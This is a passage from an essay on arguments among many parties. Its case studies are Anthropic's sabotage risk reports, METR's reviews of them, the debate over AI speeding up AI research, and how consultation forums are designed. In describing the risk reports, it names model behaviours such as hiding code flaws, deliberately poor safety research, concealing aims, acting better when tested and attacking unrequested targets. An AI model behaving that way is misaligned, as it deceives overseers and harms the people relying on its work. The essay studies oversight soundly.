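|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | 61.5% | 16.9% |
| Vote on the conclusion | 48.5% | 11.4% |
| Require every reviewer to accept both premises | 11.8% | 0.9% |

Voting on the premises accepts more true claims but also more false ones. A regulator that worries more about releasing an unsafe model than about delaying a safe one might prefer unanimity, but with reviewers this unreliable, a unanimity rule would reject most safe models. If each reviewer were right 90% of the time, unanimity would accept a true claim 53% of the time.

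The panel should therefore choose its voting method before the reviewers report. Otherwise, a chair who knows the three reviewers' views can get the claim accepted by holding a vote on the premises, or rejected by holding a vote on the conclusion.

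## A developer's risk report and its reviewers

The panel of three imaginary reviewers had to give one joint verdict, but reviewers of actual AI models can publish separate ones. On October 28, 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models. Two reviews came out with it, one by Anthropic employees and one by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, but the 2025 exchange is the easiest to follow because METR gave a verdict on each of Anthropic's main claims and described how it had questioned the company.

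### What Anthropic claimed

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute substantially to later catastrophes. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It might, for example, hide flaws in code, do safety research badly on purpose, or distort decisions inside a government.

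The claim covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, used inside or outside the company, and future models that stayed within stated limits. It did not cover people's misuse of a model, for example to make biological weapons. Anthropic described the report as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models.

Anthropic examined nine routes by which sabotage might happen, and gave three reasons for thinking all of them unlikely:

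1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially when it has to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

### What METR could see and ask

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process, which officially began on August 20. A small METR team read the unredacted draft of the risk report. The team also received a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to determine that Opus 4 did not cross one of its danger thresholds.

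METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. This was an unusually explicit version of the opening stage of a critical discussion. But METR could not publish the answers, so readers know only the questions.

METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed one and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

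Anthropic and METR both relied on the text in which the model reasons before it answers, because people can read it for signs of bad intentions. That text is less trustworthy if training has rewarded or punished the model for what it writes there. Anthropic first said that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR did not need a rival theory of Opus 4 to prompt this revision. Two organisations could have asked a similar question about the Nimrod safety case, but neither did.

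The internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, worked at the company whose claim they were checking. According to Bowman and colleagues, both the internal team and METR endorsed the conclusion about risk but raised concerns about parts of the argument and evidence. METR had read a draft of the internal review before finishing its own, so the two endorsements are not entirely independent.

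### The same conclusion, with different weight on the reasons

METR assessed sixteen claims. It agreed with fourteen and "mostly" agreed with the other two, Anthropic's second and third reasons. The published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

The main dispute was about concealment. Anthropic argued that its second reason followed partly from its first, because a model that fails at complex tasks could hardly keep a complex plan secret. METR accepted that Opus 4 failed at complex tasks, but replied that concealing an aim might be simple. A model could hide it by habit, without working out how in writing. METR also thought Anthropic trusted its behavioural tests too much, because a model might behave better when it recognises a test.

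These objections matter because of how the three reasons fit together. Roughly, a model could carry out serious sabotage only if it had the capability, could conceal what it was doing and had a lasting motive, so all three of Anthropic's reasons would have to be wrong. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But a model that easily concealed its aims would also do well on Anthropic's tests for bad aims, so the second and third reasons could fail together. If they always did, the chance would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how METR could accept the conclusion and still say that its disagreement had slightly lowered its confidence.

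METR still considered sabotage unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and because of experience with earlier models. Anthropic had used both reasons too, but METR relied more on the model's limited abilities and less on the evidence about its goals.

METR did have a separate reason to question a smaller point, Anthropic's claim about "tens of minutes". It thought Opus 4 might manage hour-long programming tasks reliably if someone spent enough on it, for instance by running it a thousand times and taking the most common answer. But METR said this would be impractical, and that a model reliable for an hour would probably still be far too weak to pose a sabotage risk.

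This is nearly the reverse of the discursive dilemma, in which majorities accept every premise but reject the conclusion. Here everyone accepted the conclusion but differed over how much each premise supported it. Such an agreement can break down without anyone changing their mind about the argument. If METR agreed mainly because the model was weak, it has less reason to agree about a stronger model, even if Anthropic's evidence about that model's aims is just as good.

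### Stronger models and harder reviews

METR (2026) next reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its reviewers read a draft of the internal review and five passages omitted from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published one review of the February version and another of the March version. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns*, Anthropic wrote the report because Opus 4.6 was approaching a threshold for models that resemble autonomous researchers. It chose to apply the stricter scrutiny in advance rather than argue about whether the model had crossed it.

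METR was less satisfied with another Anthropic report that spring. The company had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. They objected to its survey evidence and to its omission of a risk. A critic can reach that verdict and still believe the risk is very low, because the verdict is about the argument.

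In August 2026, the Japanese trade site ITmedia reported, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in a report covering Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it called Model 2. In 2025 the difference between the two ratings had hardly mattered. METR agreed in the summary of its review that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was "low", and later in the same review that the risk from internal use of Opus 4 was "very low". Once a company treats these as separate grades, a reviewer who calls the risk "low" may be disagreeing with a developer who calls it "very low".

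The argument had also changed. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of eight main claims about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The claim METR had found most convincing in 2025, that the models are unreliable at complex tasks, is not among the eight. METR had anticipated this problem in its pilot review, where it advised Anthropic to find ways to set an upper limit on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

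Anthropic also included a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. Claude's agreement that Claude models probably don't have hidden aims is poor evidence, since a model with hidden aims would have reason to say the same. An objection from Claude would be more useful, because readers could check whether it was sound.

METR published two reviews of this report, each on a single section. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described theirs, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

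For the second review, on automated research, METR had much more access, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but calls it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed while the risk is still low. Someone who asked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk would miss its judgement about the threshold.

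### Criticism from outside

Some critics who had no part in the reviews wrote mostly about the arrangement that produced them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter as thezvi, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy behind the risk reports depends on trusting Anthropic, with few firm commitments that outsiders can hold it to. His *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through the August report. One of its headings is about how much Anthropic had exposed the models' written reasoning to "grading pressure". Anthropic had corrected itself on that subject a year earlier, in response to METR's question.

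In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not. He was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR permanent access like that of employees. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors some regulators station inside banks. Gyges replied that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. To support the second point, he quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building with some of them. He argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit.

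In October Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from computer security professionals. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that whatever they had no time to read would go unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

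None of these critics offered a competing estimate of the sabotage risk from Opus 4. Gyges's criticism of METR, for instance, could be correct even if every model METR has reviewed is harmless.

### Opponent, audience or third party

Anthropic supplies the evidence, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for choosing external reviewers and for the access they get. The reviewers therefore depend on the proponent in a way that an ordinary opponent does not.

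The company regards such a reviewer as an independent third party. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer and may not, for example, own its shares or take its funding. In a November statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the companies it works with give it access to their models and free use of them. METR needs that access and could lose it.

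Gyges sees METR as able to do only what Anthropic allows. His point about authority is a good objection to Amodei's comparison with banks, because a bank supervisor acts for a regulator that can impose penalties. In argumentation theory's terms, it shows that METR is not a judge, but METR could still be a good opponent, because an opponent needs only the freedom to ask questions and publish its objections.

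His point about social ties is more serious, since a reviewer with friends at the company might ask gentler questions. The published record is some evidence against this, though it cannot include questions METR never thought to ask. METR pressed Anthropic about the training pressure, found the case about automated research inadequate, and disputed whether the July models were still below the warning threshold.

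An opponent also has to be free to publish, and a developer with a veto could break the freedom rule by blocking a review. In 2025 a nondisclosure agreement required METR to send Anthropic its review before publication. METR understood the purpose to be protecting confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. Even an unused veto makes favourable reviews less informative, because readers cannot tell whether an unfavourable one would have been published. The publication of the unfavourable review in May 2026 reduces that worry.

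According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six METR employees may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data. Redaction can still leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster.

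METR's role changed during the pilot. While it was asking questions, it was an opponent of the elementary kind. Like Plantin's third party, it had no side to support when it began. Once convinced, it published its agreement and from then on supported Anthropic's claim before the public. METR was always more than an audience, because Anthropic had to answer it. The audience was everyone who could read the reviews but not the evidence behind them.

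### Which assumptions held

The participants were answering different questions.

| Participant | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's authors, 2025 | How great is the sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1? | Very low, but not negligible |
| Anthropic's internal reviewers, 2025 | Is that rating right, and is the case for it sound? | The rating is right, but parts of the case raise concerns |
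| METR, 2025 | The same, and are the redactions fair? | The rating is right and the redactions are fair, with twelve remaining issues |
| METR, May 2026 | Has Anthropic supported its conclusion about automated research? | Not adequately |
| METR, November 2026 | Was the risk from the July models low, and were they still below the warning threshold? | The risk was low, but they may have crossed the threshold |
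| Gyges | Can METR hold Anthropic in check? | No |
| Mowshowitz | Does Anthropic's policy bind it? | Too little; it depends on trust |

Assumption 1, that there are two parties, held fairly well for the private part of the 2025 review, in which METR questioned and Anthropic answered. Lewiński, however, counts parties by their positions. All three groups in 2025 agreed on the size of the risk, so by his definition there was only one party, even though METR and Anthropic had argued for two months. Including the outside critics still does not make this a polylogue in his strict sense, because they were answering other questions. His definition counts only rival answers, so it leaves out most of what happened here, since the reviewers mainly contributed doubts.

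Assumption 2 failed because "very low", "low" and "high" are contrary ratings. METR's verdict in May 2026 was therefore no reason to conclude that the risk was high.

The review took place in more than one setting, contrary to assumption 3. METR and Anthropic had common evidence and agreed rules inside the confidential channel, while readers had a redacted report and a summary of the questions. Neither Gyges nor Anthropic could use a confidential premise when arguing against the other in public.

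METR's statement that the redactions were small and justified is a counterexample to assumption 4. Anthropic learned from it that METR would not object to the redactions. The public received an assurance about passages they could not read, and METR would owe them an explanation if something important turned out to be missing. Anthropic needed no such assurance because it knew what the passages contained.

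Assumption 5, that a party who stays silent concedes, would have misled anyone who relied on it. In the pilot, METR avoided the problem by stating a verdict on each claim. Its two reviews of the August 2026 report covered only misalignment and automated research, but the report also assesses the risk that AI will help people make chemical and biological weapons. METR's silence about that part means only that those reviews did not examine it. Likewise, Anthropic published its report in 2025 with twelve of METR's objections outstanding, but this does not mean it accepted them.

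Assumption 6 held only for the main claim. METR stopped doubting that the risk was low, which resolves that difference of opinion by the standard of pragma-dialectics. But METR still objected to Anthropic's reasoning, Anthropic stood by it, and both published their positions. The question came up again with the next model.

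## One claim about AI-driven research, argued in several venues

METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed a threshold for the speed of research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about METR's findings, Luisa Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development by the time it reaches the threshold, so concluding that its models have crossed it would commit the company to a good deal of work.

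Between July and November 2026, Anthropic, its chief executive, METR and a group of economists all published something that readers could take as an answer to the question of whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, but they were mostly measuring different things.

### What Anthropic published

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing the model's tests and risks. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, it wrote that the model "does not cross our threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. In its August risk report, the company again said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. Its estimates of the speed-up then rose. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the September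 card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This was one of his two reasons for arguing for a slower pace. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He called for evaluators inside every leading AI company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an understanding with authoritarian governments.

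Five days later Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's research AI performs and is addressed to the public, third parties and governments. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale it uses, developed by the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic examined internal records such as Slack messages and concluded that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It found no work at AL5.

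### What METR and the economists measured

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. Its main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and its other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at "around twice" the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

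The ratio depends on the earlier period as much as on the recent one. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, or 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier years were unusually slow and 12 points would have been normal, the ratio is only about 1.6. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged this possibility. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and so may overstate the improvement. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed it up further.

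The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether such a speed-up could keep itself going. They model a loop in which better AI makes research more productive, which in turn improves AI. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop.

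Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in the models speeds up research enough to produce a further 0.5% improvement, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The effect dies away, and the total gain is 2%, double the original. If the first 1% instead led to a further 1.1%, each round would be larger than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

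| Text | Likely readers | Question | Measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cards and August risk report | Customers, and people who check its safety policy | Has AI brought two years of progress in one? | A threshold in company policy | No |
| Amodei's September essay | The industry, governments and the public | Should AI companies slow down? | No number attached to "drastically" | Yes, partly because AI is speeding up AI |
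| Anthropic's index | The public, third parties and governments | How much of the research does Claude do? | Share of work at each level of automation | Claude leads 26% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Economists and other researchers | Would the acceleration sustain itself? | Product of elasticities | Not at present |
| METR, November | Anthropic, and a public that sees less | How fast is progress, and why? | Growth in test scores, interviews, unpublished data | About twice as fast, mostly because of AI |

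Only Anthropic's index post names its readers in so many words, so the rest of that column is partly guesswork.

### Whether the statements conflict

Claude can lead 26% of the work without making it twice as fast. If Claude led 26 days' worth of tasks in a project of 100 working days and finished them instantly, while everyone else worked at the old speed, the project would take 74 days, which is 1.35 times as fast. To finish in 50 days, people would also have to do the remaining work about one and a half times as fast. They may well do so, since Anthropic says that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work. But the index does not measure how much time that saves. Some of what Claude leads may also be work that nobody would have done otherwise, which saves no time.

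Amodei's essay is harder to reconcile with the system cards, but the two are compatible. In the cards, the company denied "dramatic" acceleration attributable to AI, while Amodei wrote that AI was advancing "drastically" faster, primarily because of AI. Most readers would see a contradiction, but the cards set the threshold for "dramatic" at a factor of two. An acceleration of 1.7 times, caused mainly by AI, would fall below that threshold and could still deserve the word "drastically". Amodei was also writing about the whole industry, not just his company. He could have prevented the confusion by giving a number.

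Amodei and METR also date the acceleration differently. Amodei puts it at roughly the summer of 2026, while METR puts the change in the index at October 2025. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now, so AI could have become the main cause by the summer.

The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are not contraries, because they don't describe the same thing at the same time. METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR's confidence interval also extends down to 1.5, so none of the estimates has to be badly wrong.

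That interval also contains 2, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether Anthropic was past the threshold. The answer also depends on how much of the acceleration is due to AI, which METR very tentatively estimates at about 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold of 2. With METR's high figure of 3, the same calculation gives 2.6, well above the threshold.

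Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the threshold "has already been crossed". Anthropic's denial dates from the summer and she was writing in November, so the two positions don't contradict each other. METR itself had only doubted the denial, calling it plausible that the July models were past the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who answered METR in November, neither repeated nor withdrew the denial. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and promised a company report that would include where Anthropic stood relative to its own policy.

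Amodei and the economists define recursive self-improvement differently, so their claims about whether it has begun can both be true, though they seem to disagree. Amodei wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry, by which he meant any dynamic in which AI's ability to build AI drives progress. Cunningham and colleagues tested for a stronger condition, that the acceleration sustains itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. Anthropic and METR agree that this has not happened at Anthropic, which is consistent with both other claims.

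*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to distinguish fast progress from self-amplifying progress. In its model, progress amplifies itself only when feedback is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further research. Progress can therefore be fast without being self-amplifying, and it can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up. When companies share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even though no single company is, so a study of Anthropic alone, however thorough, could not rule out self-amplification across the field.

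### What "accelerating or not" leaves out

A journalist who put Amodei and METR in an "accelerating" camp, and the system cards and the economists in a "not accelerating" camp, would misreport at least two of these texts. Anthropic denied that it had reached a twofold acceleration, but it published estimates of 1.5 and 1.7. Tom Cunningham and his colleagues denied that the process was self-sustaining, which is consistent with a very large acceleration. Cunningham, their lead author, works at METR, so the two camps would also set him against other METR researchers on a question where they may not disagree.

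Anthropic's employees have given figures that could support a more startling "yes". In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is different from the speed of the whole company. It had been equally strict about a survey that Anthropic cited as a sign of low risk. In its May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) objected to that survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

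Small changes of wording can have the same effect. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude "drives" more than a quarter of the research, while the word in the index is "leads". Someone who drives a research programme usually decides its direction, but at AL4 a human still sets the task and supervises. Ghaffary added that Claude "also collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work. In Mint's account, the figure of more than 90% includes the work Claude leads, so collaboration alone is about 65%.

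### From a measurement to a policy

The question of how fast Anthropic is moving has few rival answers, and most of them overlap. When Amodei used the acceleration as a reason to slow down, he took it into a dispute over what should be done about the pace of AI, where the answers are much further apart.

- Amodei wants companies and governments to agree on a slower pace, without a halt. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added a proposal for legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
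- Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued, according to Ghaffary, that companies would pace AI safely on their own.
- President Trump called the fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.
- The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw the call to slow down as an attempt to hold back China's AI development, as Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports.
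- Others, in Alberto's survey of reactions, thought that pacing was nowhere near enough and that the technology had to stop.

This is a polylogue in Lewiński's strict sense, with several parties defending contrary answers to one open question. Few of them would have to change their minds if someone proved that Anthropic's research was exactly twice as fast. Amodei sees a faster pace as a reason for restraint, while Trump, whom Alberto quotes as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", could treat it as a reason to hurry. Knowing that someone believes AI is accelerating is therefore not enough to tell which policy they support.

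### Different things to different audiences

Some critics looked at who was making the claim. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, boasting of a $30 trillion market, and winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* finds a tension between the warnings and the fundraising.

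A sharper charge is that Anthropic tells each audience what serves the company's interests. It told people who checked its safety policy that AI had not doubled the pace, which put off the measures tied to that threshold. (In Lewiński's terms, Anthropic might have performed two acts with the card, informing outsiders about the pace and excusing itself from acting on it yet.) Amodei described a drastic acceleration to the public, which made his warning urgent. Investors could read the index as evidence of how capable Claude had become.

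Anthropic's best answer is that it made all these statements in public, so any audience can quote what it told another. The index post links to Amodei's essay and notes that its figures would change if the industry agreed on a slower pace. The statements therefore form a single list of commitments, which the government in the budget debate would have needed to avoid. They are also consistent, because Claude can lead a quarter of the work and speed it up a great deal without doubling its pace.

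Self-interest also doesn't show that the denial was false. A company had a reason to deny crossing the threshold if it wanted to avoid expense, but it also had a reason to announce the crossing if it wanted to impress investors, so a critic could have explained either answer by pointing to a motive.

METR's finding about the August risk report is harder to answer. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read the public version, a private version and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR compared what Anthropic told the public with what the company's own data showed about the same matter, so Anthropic cannot reply that it was answering a different question. The report may still have been right that the threshold had not been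 reached, since acceleration could have been higher than reported and still below it. But readers who relied on the report would have thought the threshold was further away than it was.

McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's November report on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and useful to rivals. In doing so, McCandlish also concedes that outsiders get a less complete account than the evaluator. Thezvi backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give the company less control over what it discloses.

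## Designing a forum for argument among many parties

If Congress subpoenaed Anthropic, the argument about its research would move to a venue where the company does not choose the questions. The same parties could then have a different argument because the rules would be different. People write the rules of every venue and could write them differently.

Lewiński and Aakhus (2022), in *Prescriptive Design of Polylogues*, think theorists' long-standing advice on how to argue well neglects the people who set up the forums where others argue. They treat a forum as something designed and give its designer one guiding question: "what disagreement(s) to have (if any)?" For example, a company that asks on what terms it should release a model has chosen a disagreement with more possible answers than if it had asked whether its tests were adequate.

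Even the number of participants is a design decision. Lewiński and Aakhus recall that James Madison, defending the United States Constitution, wanted a House of Representatives large enough for free discussion but small enough that passion would not overrule reason. Twitter's founders gave less thought to size, and one of them, Evan Williams, admitted that he had been wrong to expect the world to improve automatically once everybody could speak freely. Designers may also have goals other than good argument, since a platform that earns money from attention can profit from bad argument.

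### Court procedure and rules of order

Lewiński reports that Sylvan compared Hamblin's two-party rules to court procedure but thought polylogues would need something closer to *Robert's Rules of Order*, the American manual for running meetings.

A trial starts with its two sides already in place, whereas under Robert's Rules any member of an assembly may propose a motion. If another member seconds it, the assembly debates it, and members can propose amendments before they vote. Nobody may speak a second time on a motion while someone who has not yet spoken wants to. This rule stops a few members from doing all the talking in a meeting of fifty, though two people taking turns don't need it.

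An assembly can therefore hear many positions, but it usually debates one motion at a time, for and against. This turns an open question into a series of yes-or-no questions, and the result can depend on their order, as it did for the prize committee. Robert's Rules partly remedy this by allowing a motion to contain a blank, such as the amount of a budget, which members can suggest any number of ways to fill. All the suggestions are open for discussion together, although the assembly still votes on them one by one until one gets a majority.

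Rules of order don't make anyone reason well. Sylvan noted that a fallacious argument can be in order. A member might argue that a well-trained model would pass the safety test, that this model passed, and that it is therefore well trained. A badly trained model might pass too, but the chair has no ground for stopping the speaker. Members may also vote without answering a single objection, whereas a judge usually has to give reasons. A forum for reviewing safety claims could combine the assembly's openness to new positions with the court's duty to answer objections.

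### Two Canadian consultations

Governments in Canada must consult Indigenous peoples about projects that may harm their rights. *Consultations with Indigenous Peoples of Canada* (Pimenova, 2020) compares the consultations on Site C, a hydroelectric dam in British Columbia, with those on the expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline.

The federal and provincial governments set up a three-person joint panel for the Site C dam, and the panel included Indigenous hearings in its environmental review. According to Pimenova, it gave equal consideration to arguments for and against the dam. On some issues it found a compromise between the evidence of the communities and that of BC Hydro, the power company proposing the dam. One result was a change to the method for estimating cumulative effects, which are the dam's effects combined with those of other developments. The objectors could change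 the method only because the panel was still working on the measurements when it heard them.

For Trans Mountain, the federal regulator, the National Energy Board, separated the Indigenous hearings from the environmental assessment. Pimenova (2024), in *Motivated Criticism in Indigenous Consultations*, describes the rules in detail:

- Communities had to apply to take part, and they took part as intervenors. As Pimenova explains the term, intervenors can comment on existing issues but cannot introduce claims of their own.
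- The Board wrote a List of Issues and considered only evidence relevant to it.
- Evidence had to be in a prescribed form, mainly in writing. Many communities doubted that they could convey their traditional knowledge adequately under the Board's procedure.
- In the 2014 hearings, participants could question the other side's evidence only through written requests.
- Anyone who missed a deadline lost the right to submit the document or objection.

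Each rule has an ordinary administrative justification, but together they reduced communities that had their own positions to commenting on someone else's. The order of events also mattered, because the Board measured later evidence against the assessments the pipeline company had already submitted. Pimenova gives the example of the Tsleil-Waututh Nation, which proposed alternative locations for the project in 2018.

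The Board did hear objections about underwater noise, but they did not change its conclusion. It had accepted that noise from the project's ships would probably disturb fish for short periods, but was "not convinced" that this would lead to larger harm. The company had made no detailed assessment, saying that no standard existed for one. In 2018 the Federal Court of Appeal found that the consultations had not adequately addressed Indigenous concerns, so the Board held new hearings. Several First Nations then cited a recent research review reporting that noise can harm the behaviour, physiology and development of fish. The Board replied that there was no direct evidence of death or unrecoverable injury, and that it was still not convinced.

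Pimenova calls this pattern "argument continuity", in which a powerful party repeats its earlier argument instead of weighing the objection. The charge of circular reasoning seems too strong here, because the Board did add a reason. Its treatment of the burden of proof is easier to criticise, since the objectors had to show that the noise injured fish, while the company did not have to show that it was harmless. In *Advancing critical discourse analysis of motivated criticism in Indigenous consultations*, Pimenova includes the rules that allocate this burden among those that let an agency rebut objectors without engaging with them.

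Two cases cannot isolate the effect of the rules. The federal government bought the Trans Mountain pipeline in 2018, and Pimenova lists the cost of that purchase as one of the government's reasons to persist, so it might have resisted objections in any forum. Governments also approved both projects, which suggests that the Site C panel changed the argument more than the outcome. Pimenova returned to the dam in a 2025 article and warned in its title that a "deliberative context" is "not the whole story".

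The Site C panel's mandate did not cover whether the dam infringed treaty rights, according to the Social Science Research Council's *First Nations and Hydropower*. So First Nations had to go to court over that question, which may have been the main one for some of them.

### Groups whose members know different things

A forum that admits every party can still fail to bring out what they know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", a design that Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Researchers give each member of a group a set of facts that favours a worse option, while the group's combined facts favour the best one.

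Suppose three reviewers are choosing between monitoring systems A and B. B has four strengths, and all three reviewers know them. A has six, but each reviewer knows only two, with no overlap. Every reviewer sees four points for B and two for A, so all three prefer B. If they pooled what they know, A would win by six to four.

Discussion may not correct the mistake. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. All three know each strength of B, so the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Only one reviewer knows each strength of A, so the chance that it comes up is 30%. On average the reviewers will hear 2.6 points for B and 1.8 for A, and they may leave the meeting more confident in the wrong choice.

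*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned much more of the information everybody already had than of the information only one member had. Groups with a hidden profile, where the best option is clear only if members pool what they know, were eight times less likely to find that option than groups whose members all had the full information.

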